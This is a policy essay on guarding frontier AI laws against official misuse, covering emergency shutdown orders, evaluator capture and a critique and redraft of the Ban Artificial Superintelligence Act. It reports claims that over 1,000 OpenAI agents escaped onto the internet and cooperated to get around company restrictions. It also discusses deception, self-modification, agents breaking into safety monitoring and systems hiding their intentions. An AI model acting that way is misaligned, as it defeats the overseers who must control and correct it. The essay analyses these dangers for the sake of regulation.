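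American agencies would need express permission to move this quickly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* explains that a new rule normally requires public consultation and then a 30-day wait. Agencies can sometimes skip these steps, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it put new chip export limits into effect within a week. But the change came a year after the original limits, and by then Nvidia had redesigned its chips to comply with them and sold the new versions in China. A statute could let agencies change test methods immediately and require them to consult the public afterwards.

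The wiretap list shows that legislative control alone does not stop a list from growing. But it lets opponents see an addition and vote against it, which they could not do when government lawyers secretly reinterpreted "relevant". Legislators can strengthen this protection by requiring a published estimate of the deaths or damage from any proposed harm, and by voting on each addition separately from the budget. A later legislature could repeal those requirements, but it would have to do so openly.

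The strongest objection is that legislatures may be too slow. Congress has still not passed a general frontier AI law, and in 2026 models took less than eight months to go from first completing the AI Security Institute's small test network to breaking into its hardest one. Legislatures also neglect lists they have already written. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how Congress regulated digital music recorders in 1992 with a definition that left out computer hard drives. By 1998 MP3 players had made the law obsolete. A similar omission involving a way to cause mass deaths would do far more harm than the loss of royalties.

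Defining harms by their results partly answers this objection. A law that lists "biological weapons" without naming germs covers a pathogen that nobody has designed yet, just as the chemical weapons ban covered Novichok before its schedules listed it. A statute could also let the agency temporarily list a new kind of harm if it met the same casualty figure as the permanent listings and did not depend on anyone's opinions. The listing would end after a fixed period unless the legislature adopted it.

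American drug law has a similar procedure. The government can ban a new drug for two years, with a possible third, to avoid an imminent hazard. In February 2018 it used this power against a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl. Congress then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025. The procedure was fast and made legislators vote, but the ban never lapsed. A temporary AI listing might well last too, so keeping it narrow would depend mostly on the casualty figure and the exclusion of opinions. The period should also be long enough for a divided legislature to act. Two years would be safer than six months, because a listing that lapsed through deadlock would expose the public to a danger the agency had already identified.

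## Dividing the power to test, decide and punish

A closed list and a published test are weak protection if one official judges the danger, chooses the remedy and imposes it. Howard Lutnick nearly had all three powers in June 2026. As Commerce Secretary, he runs the department that contains both CAISI, which tests models, and the bureau that enforces export controls. He did not need approval from a court or Congress before his letter to Anthropic took effect.

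If a statute assigns testing, decisions and punishment to different people, an official who wants to punish a company needs help from others who may not share the motive. But the extra steps take time, which matters when a model could help someone attack a hospital the same day. Dividing the powers also creates more bodies that a president or a developer can try to influence.

### Who could stop a model under each proposal

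OpenAI's blueprint leaves the final decision on release to the developer. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend precautions, but it could not approve or block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, perhaps for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

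Khan objects that a model would then be released because the regulator was too busy, and that liability after a catastrophe would not undo the harm. But release by default stops a government from stalling a review to punish a company. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic release. If the law allowed only one fixed-length extension, CAISI would get more time but officials still could not stall indefinitely.

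The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft by two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that the draft would move CAISI out of the standards institute that houses it, authorise $100 million a year for it and have it license private auditors. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records. Bullock finds it unclear what would happen if the auditor reported that a developer's precautions were inadequate.

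The draft would also let CAISI make "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run the auditing scheme. Bullock welcomes broad rulemaking because a developer can satisfy California's law with a safety framework that has almost no substance. But an agency without clear power to act on a bad audit will be tempted to expand its authority by reading that power into a clause like this one. Bullock would prefer Congress to write the enforcement power into the statute, partly because courts have become sceptical of such readings.

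Anthropic proposes letting an agency block a model, but only on limited grounds. The agency could act if the developer had not published the required reports, or if the outside evaluator was biased, unqualified or short of time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could not act on its own view of the risk. The remedies range from fines to a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use.

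Under one of Anthropic's options, the agency would have to sue for these remedies. If a catastrophe were imminent, it could impose a provisional order itself, but the order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and a developer could get a fast court review.

Anthropic presents court enforcement as an option that legislators may combine with others or leave out, so Congress could adopt the blocking power without the court. The design also gives the agency no grounds to act if intelligence services learn of a danger that the evaluators missed. Legislators could let the agency demand a re-evaluation, due within a day or two.

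The Atlantic Council article on the Fable 5 shutdown proposes letting the export-control bureau restrict a model only based on a written CAISI finding. Before suspending public access, the government would have to find "broad, ongoing harm". The finding would go to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

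This division is weaker than it looks, because the same cabinet secretary could press CAISI for a finding and then tell the bureau to act on it. The word "ongoing" is also too narrow. If friendly researchers found a way past a model's safeguards before any criminal did, no harm would be under way yet, but "imminent" would cover that case.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for broader government powers in November 2026 than he had in June. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* took the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model and proposed limiting any blocking power to Anthropic's four risks, with protection against "political favoritism". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation that would let the government block training and use inside a company, as well as releases, if they posed "an unacceptable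 risk to the public". That phrase is looser than the list of four risks, and drafters should restore the list.

Amodei would also make developers wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. An agency could lengthen the wait "substantially", and without a maximum, an official could use it to hold back one company while its rivals caught up.

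| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, with yearly outside audits | Only the developer | Published findings and a deadline |
| Great American AI Act draft | Auditors licensed by CAISI | Unclear | Licensing rules |
| Anthropic, June | Outside evaluators, perhaps later an agency | A court or an agency, depending on the option | Listed violations and equal treatment |
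| Atlantic Council | CAISI | Export-control bureau | Written finding, notice to Congress, 30-day expiry |
| Amodei, November | Agencies or licensed outsiders, plus evaluators inside the company | The government | A "well-defined administrative process" |

Victims can also punish a developer by suing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from such lawsuits, and agrees. One advantage of private lawsuits, which neither stresses, is that no official can start one against an enemy or drop one against a friend. But they come too late to prevent a catastrophe, and a company facing claims for thousands of deaths might be unable to pay.

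### Whether the government should have this power at all

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, asks why the companies need a law. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reports the argument that developers who think AI is moving too fast can slow down without Washington's permission. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the suspicion behind such remarks, which is that the leading companies may want rules that shut out new competitors. A licence that costs $50 million to obtain would inconvenience Anthropic but put a start-up out of business.

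In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues mainly against state ownership and prefers generally applicable regulation. His objection that officials who control the technology end up choosing which firms and technical solutions succeed also applies to release decisions. Londono's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Cato Institute, 2026) warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

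Any company is free to slow down by itself, as Sacks says, but it would lose customers to rivals that did not, and its restraint would not stop a developer that sees no danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, finds Amodei's plan too weak and would rather pause AI research and seek an international agreement. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while risk assessment is still so poor. Lifland would still give the government a blocking power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

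The government blocked two models in 2026 without a statute, which weakens the case for having none. But Thierer and Londono would have good reason to oppose a new law that added to the older powers instead of replacing them.

A compromise is unlikely to come quickly. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled and that Democrats, who take over both chambers of Congress in January, may get a chilly response from the White House. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have met a similar reception outside Anthropic.

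### What existing watchdogs have changed

Several of these proposals depend on outsiders who can see secret evidence and raise objections. The United States and Britain have tried this with counter-terrorism powers.

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) in 2004, inside the White House. In 2007 White House staff made more than 200 changes to the board's first report, and one member resigned in protest. Congress then made the board a separate agency, but it had no members until 2012 and no chairman until May 2013, shortly before the first story from Edward Snowden's leaks. Its greatest success was probably its 2014 report on the phone records programme. The board could not order the NSA to do anything, but its findings gave Congress strong grounds for ending bulk collection the next year.

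The board then spent most of 2017 and 2018 without enough members to act. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving one member, who could not issue reports for the board alone. In May a federal judge ruled that dismissing the two members who had sued was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling.

The surveillance court's outside advisers have a narrower job. Since 2015 the court has had to appoint one when a case raises a "novel or significant" legal question, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. That year an adviser, Amy Jeffress, argued that the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data for information about Americans were too loose, and lost. In 2018 advisers made a similar argument to another judge and won. After an appeal, the FBI had to record which searches concerned Americans and write down a reason before reading the results.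 FBI staff still ran thousands of improper searches after that, which suggests that winning the legal argument was easier than changing their habits.

The court decides when to appoint an adviser, and it appointed none when the FBI applied four times, in 2016 and 2017, to wiretap Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to expand the court advisers' role in politically sensitive cases, but the House and Senate never agreed on a final bill.

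Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is usually a senior barrister who works part-time and can read secret files. Ministers must put the reviewer's reports before Parliament, but they need not follow them. In 2015 the reviewer, David Anderson, recommended that judges authorise surveillance warrants. The next year Parliament required a judge to approve warrants, but ministers still decided first whether to issue them.

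Other warnings from the reviewers had less effect. Lord Carlile, Anderson's predecessor, complained for years that police overused a power to stop and search people without suspicion. Police still used it more than 200,000 times in 2008–09, and ministers abandoned it only after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it in 2010. In 2014 Anderson warned that the definition of terrorism could cover journalists and bloggers who published something officials thought dangerous to public health or safety. Ministers did not change the wording, and an appeals court narrowed its meaning in 2016. The reviewer's post was vacant for about seven months from late 2018.

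These watchdogs had the most effect when a court or legislature acted on their findings, and governments weakened them most easily by leaving seats empty. An AI statute could give a reviewer access to the secret test questions and to a log of every request officials make to a developer. It could also suspend the agency's emergency power while the reviewer's post is vacant, which would give a president a reason to fill it. The agency could still ask a court for an order, so a vacancy would slow the response to a dangerous model without preventing it.

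### What the Supreme Court has left of agency independence

Congress used to protect regulators from political pressure by letting the president dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect or misconduct. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission this way, overruling a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of other commissions without giving a reason.

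The reasoning would almost certainly apply to an AI regulator. The Court treated issuing binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing companies in the government's name as executive powers, and held that the president must be able to dismiss whoever uses them. On the same day it upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new agency would lack.

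A president could therefore dismiss AI commissioners for refusing to act against a disliked company, or for insisting on acting against a favoured one, even if Congress had designated the commission as independent by statute. Requiring the agency to sue before it can block a model would not protect the commissioners either, since the president could tell them whom to sue. In the United States, the best reason to give the final decision to a court is that the president could not dismiss the judge.

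Congress can still make an agency harder to misuse. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority of votes. Suppose an AI commission has five seats, three held by the president's party, and the statute requires four votes to block a model. At least one member from the other party would have to agree. A president who dismissed both opposition members would be left with three votes and could block nothing. But a president who wanted no safety enforcement could disable the commission by dismissing two members.

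The head of a body that only informs Congress may be safer from dismissal by the president. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in the *Slaughter* opinion that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. The Government Accountability Office already audits federal spending for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head. Congress could have the office check CAISI's test questions and findings. But Congress could not give such an office the power to block a model, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power.

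### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Developers can also influence a safety regime, usually more quietly than a president would. Illinois requires outside audits but lets each company hire and pay its own auditor. Bullock expects a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Anthropic's proposal would increase this danger, because the agency could act on the risk itself only after the developer or the evaluator had found it. An evaluator who wanted to keep a client could protect it from the government by writing a mild report.

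There is good evidence that changing how auditors are paid can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants that had hired their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their emissions. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone.

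Anthropic suggests similar measures, including a common industry fund, waiting periods before evaluators may take jobs with developers, and random assignment of evaluators in high-stakes cases. It also suggests that government agencies rate the evaluators. That could work if outsiders could check the ratings. Otherwise, an official could give a poor rating to any evaluator who declined to find fault with a company the official disliked.

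Khan questions whether private evaluators are necessary. Governments usually turn to private evaluators when officials have too much work, but there are only about five frontier developers. CAISI could test their models directly and would not depend on them for fees. It would still need staff who had worked at those companies and might hope to return, so Khan wants recusal rules and cooling-off periods. Developers could also influence CAISI through its tests, because under OpenAI's blueprint they would help it decide how to measure their own AI-accelerated research. Khan would let them contribute but leave the final wording to CAISI.

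The FAA, Amodei's model for a regulator, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's own 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of such employees in 2020. The FAA had relied on them because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the government did. AI regulators also know less about AI systems than the companies that build them.

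Evaluators who work inside the company would know more, because they could see a worrying result the day it appeared instead of reading about it in a report. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for evaluators with access much like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But working alongside the people they judge could make evaluators less independent. American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants and normally move them after no more than seven years, and an AI statute could rotate evaluators much sooner.

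Another way to limit capture is to require two testers with separate funding, such as CAISI and an evaluator paid from a common fund. Suppose each wrongly flags 10 percent of safe models and misses 10 percent of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the government can block a model only when both testers flag it, it will wrongly block 1 percent of safe models but miss 19 percent of dangerous ones. If one flag is enough, it will wrongly block 19 percent of safe models and miss 1 percent of dangerous ones. A sensible rule would allow extra testing or a very short pause when either tester flags a model, but require both to flag it for a longer ban. In practice, the testers would share some methods and former colleagues, so they would make some of the same mistakes, and a second tester would help less than in this example.

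### An urgent case, day by day

Suppose researchers find a way past a public model's safeguards that lets the model break into company networks. The timetable below combines the Atlantic Council article's deadlines with Anthropic's idea of a provisional order. Neither proposal sets a date for the court hearing, so the timetable's seven days are an illustration. American judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and it normally lasts no more than 14 days.

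| Day | Step | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | CAISI issues a written finding, and a separate agency orders a pause | The finding must name a listed harm and a test result |
| 2 | Congressional committees receive the finding | Includes the secret evidence |
| 7 | A judge hears the government and the developer | The order ends unless the judge upholds it |
| 30 | The order expires | Renewal needs new evidence and the judge's approval |

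The hearing would have mattered more than the expiry date in the Fable 5 case. The order came on 12 June, so Congress would have had the finding by 14 June and a judge would have heard the case by 19 June. The order would have expired after 30 days, on 12 July, but the government lifted its last controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to the terms. A 30-day limit does little to prevent bargaining if a company is losing customers every day.

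The timetable is fast enough for a cyber threat only because the order comes before the hearing. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to break into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. If the agency had to sue first, criminals who learned of the flaw on a Friday evening could finish before a court opened on Monday. A developer can comply much faster. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes, and it switched off both models the same evening.

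Most of the delay would probably come before day 0, while CAISI reproduced the flaw and checked whether other models could do the same work. A statute could require it to keep a team ready to do both within a day. If that were still too slow, the agency could order a 72-hour pause on a preliminary finding, but only if someone had demonstrated the flaw to CAISI's staff. Verbal evidence, which is all Anthropic says it received in June, would not be enough.

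The first order can rest on incomplete evidence, but it needs a firm minimum. Suppose the flaw would cause $20 million of damage a day if CAISI's fears are correct, and a pause costs lawful users $5 million a day. The pause is worthwhile if CAISI has more than a 25 percent chance of being right. But if an official claimed that the damage could reach $2 billion a day, any chance above 0.25 percent would justify the same pause. The law should therefore require the demonstrated flaw, however large the estimated damage.

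The agency should also choose the narrowest order that would work, such as turning off the model's hacking-related functions or limiting them to vetted customers. A complete shutdown takes the model away from people defending networks. No order will help much once a model's files are available to download, because the government cannot recall the copies. The agency has to decide on those models before release, when there is usually time for a court to hear the case first.

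A hearing is a check only if somebody argues against the government. Anthropic did not go to court in June, and other developers may also put officials' goodwill ahead of a legal challenge. The court should therefore appoint an adviser with security clearance to contest every emergency order, even if the developer does not, and should let affected customers take part. This would avoid the weakness of the surveillance court, whose judges can decide a case without hearing from an adviser.

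## Testing a draft against misuse

Courts and reviewers can enforce only the limits that a legislature wrote down, so the best time to find a dangerous phrase is before the vote. Most drafters check whether a bill would do what they intend. A misuse test checks what someone with other intentions could do with it, in five steps:

1. Assume that the power will belong to an official who wants to silence a critic or help a friend.
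2. List everything this official could do without breaking the law.
3. Find the phrase that permits each act.
4. Redraft those phrases.
5. Confirm that the new draft still covers the real dangers.

The test imagines an official who obeys the law, because no wording restrains one who ignores it. Britain's order against Landsbanki and France's house arrests of climate activists were both lawful. A phrase fails if a court that usually defers to the government could accept the official's reading, even if a better reading exists. The list of possible abuses should include favours, such as approving a friend's model while a rival waits, and anything the official could do under older laws that the draft leaves in force. People find it easier to imagine abuse by the other party, so someone from each party should write a list. The drafter should also write down the real dangers before changing anything,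 or they will be tempted to forget any that the new wording misses.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a good bill to practise on because it responds to an extreme danger in very broad language. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, as H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause work on advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face forced dissolution (a "corporate death penalty").

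The sponsors gave their reasons in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. They said OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. In one case, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found a way onto the internet and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also pointed out that all three companies had once promised to stop development if it outpaced their safeguards.

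Some of the industry's own staff agree with them. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, but later bills may reuse its wording. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Casar called in November for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the next Congress, and pointed to the Sanders bill when asked how such a ban would work.

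The sponsors described the ban in a September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) and Reason describe the bill as introduced, which differs from the summary in several places.

| | Sponsors' summary | Bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so | Beats human performance in most domains or tasks |
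| Threat to people | Can plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| Precursor traits | None listed as such | Six, any one of which is enough for a ban |
| "Advanced" AI | No figure | Trained with 10²⁵ or more operations |

### Undermining the government

The word "undermining" is the easiest for an official to misuse. Overthrowing a government is a fairly definite event, but newspapers, opposition parties and whistleblowers routinely undermine governments. An official could claim that a model can undermine the US government because it helps reporters search leaked documents or helps a campaign run thousands of local groups. The phrase doesn't require violence or a crime. It would permit the same kind of control as Ant Group's category of "subversive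 political advocacy", but backed by prison sentences.

The better reading is probably that a system must be able to disempower humanity, and that the words about the government only illustrate how. But "including by" suggests that undermining the government is one way of disempowering humanity, so an official could argue that proving a system can undermine the government also proves it can disempower humanity. The federal crime of seditious conspiracy avoids this problem because it requires force. A drafter could also require force, or delete the example, since a system that can disempower humanity is dangerous whether or not it undermines the government.

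Neither Stan nor Cappelletti mentions the phrase when describing the introduced bill. The definition is safer without the phrase, but "disempowerment" still needs a meaning. An official could apply the word to a model that puts millions of people out of work, or to one that persuades them not to vote.

### Comparing a model with people

The comparison with human performance leaves open which people, which tasks and how many tasks. Suppose testers give a model 100 tasks, and it beats the average adult at 70 and the average specialist at 40. The model beats people at most tasks if an official compares it with average adults, but not if the official compares it with specialists. If the official then removed 25 of the tasks it lost to specialists, it would beat them at 40 of the remaining 75, a majority. An official could compare a disliked company's model with average adults and a favoured company's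 model with specialists without changing the law.

Marcus, an AI researcher who supports an AI agency and might accept a temporary pause, made this objection on the day of the announcement. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he called the proposal naive about benchmarking and warned that it would "leave room for authoritarians to play games with the rules". The words "match or exceed" in the summary made such games even easier. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The introduced bill sets a higher bar, but its threshold still depends on how clever a system is rather than what harm it could do. A model could beat people at translation, chess and tax law without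 endangering anyone.

The Resistbot petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives a reasonable reply from the sponsors' side, which it attributes to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He reportedly argues that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that proof of superintelligence may come too late. Competition law does depend on expert disputes about what counts as a monopoly, but the two sides usually argue those disputes before a judge. The sponsors compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but there is no agreed way to measure superintelligence, so it matters much more who employs the expert.

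### Precursor traits that existing models may have

Reason reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, lists six of them, and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: the ability to give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the ability to deceive humans, and the ability to modify the system's own functions.

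Deception is the trait closest to content control. Any model that can write a detective story or bluff at poker can deceive people, so an official could apply the ban to nearly every model. An official who thought a chatbot's answers about an election were false could also cite them as evidence that it can deceive. "Uplift" refers to the right danger, but unless the draft specifies a baseline and a minimum amount, the term might cover even a chemistry tutor.

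The research trait may already cover leading models. Reason notes that the sponsors said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. A developer could argue that doing a quarter of the tasks is not automating "the process", but it would find it harder to deny that the models greatly accelerate it.

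The sponsors may not see this as a fault, since they think current models are already out of control. But if every leading developer breaks the law on the day it takes effect, the government has to choose which to prosecute first. Reason adds that recklessness is enough for criminal penalties, so executives could face them without intending to break the law. A company in that position would have a strong incentive to agree if an official asked it to change its chatbot's political answers.

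### The pause and the power to define "advanced" AI

The pause itself is harder to misuse against one company. It applies to anyone working on a system above 10²⁵ operations, whatever the official thinks of them, and outsiders can estimate who is above that threshold.

The danger comes when the pause is due to end. Stan reports that it would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could prolong it by leaving a few posts empty, as presidents have done with the privacy board. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The secretary could approve a friend's application in a week and study a rival's for a year. A fixed end date would stop a president from prolonging the pause this way. A deadline for each application, with a right to go to court if the department misses it, would make it harder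 for the secretary to play favorites.

A number also protects developers only if officials cannot easily change it. A secretary who could redefine "advanced" AI alone could lower the figure to reach a small company, or add a second test that only one company failed. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Republican senator Josh Hawley, handles this better. According to CongressDocket, it sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the energy secretary can replace that definition only by a rule that Congress approves.

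Hawley's bill fails the misuse test in its definition of an "adverse AI incident", which includes a "significant erosion of civil liberties or markets". One administration could apply that to a chatbot that discourages people from buying guns, and the next could apply it to a chatbot that discourages them from joining a union.

### A redraft

Some critics have suggested replacing the ban with a condition. Marcus recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre, under which developers could build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only after showing "a capable independent authority" that they have sufficient control over them. This gives companies a goal to work towards, but whoever runs the authority decides what counts as sufficient and could reject a rival's controls indefinitely.

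The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks it is more important and practical to regulate a closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, than to regulate superintelligence, compute or harm. Narayanan distinguishes this loop from automating research tasks, which leaves people in charge of the overall process. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone knows what a ban on recursive self-improvement would prohibit, and asks whether it would cover a coding agent that improves a training system, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. A rule requiring human approval avoids that difficulty, because an inspector can check compliance from a company's records without measuring intelligence.

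The following wording is illustrative. It uses the definition of "catastrophic harm" that California, New York and Illinois already share, with thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

1. This act covers AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The secretary may propose another figure, which takes effect only if Congress enacts it.
2. A system has escaped control if it keeps running after an authorised order to stop, copies itself to a computer where it has no permission to run, or enters a computer or network that it has no permission to use.
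3. A developer must stop training and using a system that has escaped control. It may resume after seven days unless a judge finds that a similar failure could cause catastrophic harm and that the developer has not fixed it.
4. A named employee must approve every training run of 10²⁵ or more operations, and must review a new system's test results before anyone uses it for AI research.
5. If a published test shows that a system gives expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon or a catastrophic cyberattack, its developer may not release it until its safeguards pass a second published test.
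6. The department must treat systems with equal test results and equal safeguards alike. It may not base any decision on the lawful opinions that a system expresses.
7. Nobody may order the destruction of a system until its developer has had a chance to appeal.

Clause 7 is there because the sponsors want the new department to supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems. Unlike a wrongful pause, which a court can lift, erasing every copy of a model can't be undone.

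The redraft should be tested for misuse too. Under clause 2, an AI agent that connected to the wrong office printer would count as having escaped control, and an official could use the incident to halt a company's work. The judge in clause 3 limits the halt to a week, but even that is expensive, and agents make such mistakes often. Limiting the third part of clause 2 to computers outside the company would remove most of these cases. But it would exempt an agent that broke into its own developer's safety monitoring, so the clause should name those systems as well.

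### What the redraft would catch and miss

| Danger | Introduced bill | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that get onto the internet without permission | Banned, if they show a precursor trait | Stopped until fixed |
| Model that can coach an amateur through making a virus | Banned | No release until its safeguards pass |
| AI that builds its successors with no human approval | Banned | Banned |
| System far cleverer than people that obeys its owner | Banned | Allowed |
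| System that hides its intentions until it can't be stopped | Banned, if anyone recognises it | Missed |

Existing models would stay legal. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest network, but OpenAI could still release the model after showing that the safeguards hold. Lorica's coding agent could also keep improving the training system, as long as a person approved the next large training run. A tired employee might approve whatever the AI recommended without reading the report carefully, and no wording can prevent that.

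The redraft's main weakness is how it handles the last two dangers in the table. It would do nothing about the enormous power an obedient superintelligence would give its owner. It also mostly takes effect only after a system fails a test or escapes control, which is unacceptable if the first serious escape would leave no chance to respond.

That person still does not need the bill's vague definitions. A law could forbid all training runs above a stated number of operations until Congress voted to allow them. It would be very broad but would leave officials almost nothing to interpret, so they could not easily turn it against one company or one opinion. It would also have serious drawbacks. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, argues that banning advances in AI would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and higher productivity. Because better methods get more capability from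 the same amount of computing, a fixed limit also might not prevent superintelligence for long. A legislature that considers the danger imminent could reasonably accept these drawbacks, but the broad rule it chooses should leave officials little discretion.

### Signs of mission creep

No draft survives every future official, so somebody should watch how a rule is used. An independent reviewer could track five signs each year:

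- the share of official actions tied to a listed risk
- the share backed by a published test result
- differences in treatment between developers with equal results
- the number of informal requests
- the time from an order to a court's review

An action here means any order, refusal, missed deadline or request that affects a particular developer. Missed deadlines count because an official can punish a developer by doing nothing.

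Suppose an agency takes 40 actions in a year, of which 25 are formal and 15 are informal requests.

| Invented year | Formal actions (25) | Informal requests (15) | All (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to a listed risk | 24 | 10 | 34 (85%) |
| Backed by a published test result | 22 | 4 | 26 (65%) |

The agency had a published result for 88 percent of its formal actions but only 27 percent of its requests, a gap hidden by totals that look tolerable. The reviewer should start with the five requests that named no listed risk. If the agency used three of them to ask a developer to change its answers about a coming election, that is content control, even if 34 of the other actions were entirely proper.

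To compare developers, the reviewer needs models with similar scores. Suppose two companies each submitted six models that scored in the same range for cyber skills, and the agency restricted five from the first company and one from the second. If it had picked six of the twelve at random, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about 8 percent of the time. That justifies questions but does not prove bias. The first company may have had weaker safeguards, but if that was the agency's reason, it should be able to show the results that support it.

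Court review can also look better than it is. Suppose that 20 of the formal actions were orders, that judges reviewed 14 after a median of six days, within a seven-day limit, and that officials withdrew the other six before any hearing. The median excludes those six, but they may be the most worrying, because a company may have made concessions to get an order lifted, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The reviewer should publish the number of withdrawn orders, how long each lasted and what the developer agreed to.

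The share of actions tied to a listed risk is the easiest sign to game, because officials can raise it to 100 percent by writing "cyber" on every form, whatever the agency's real aim. If the agency takes 40 actions in a year, a reviewer with security clearance can read every file and judge whether the stated risk fits. A published test result is harder to fake, though an agency can still choose to test only the companies it wants to restrict.

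The count of informal requests can be misleading. It may rise because officials have started keeping honest records, or fall because they have switched to phone calls that go unrecorded. Developers should keep their own logs and send them to the reviewer in confidence. If the agency recorded 15 requests and the developers recorded 23, the reviewer would know that at least eight were missing from the official log, and which officials had made them.
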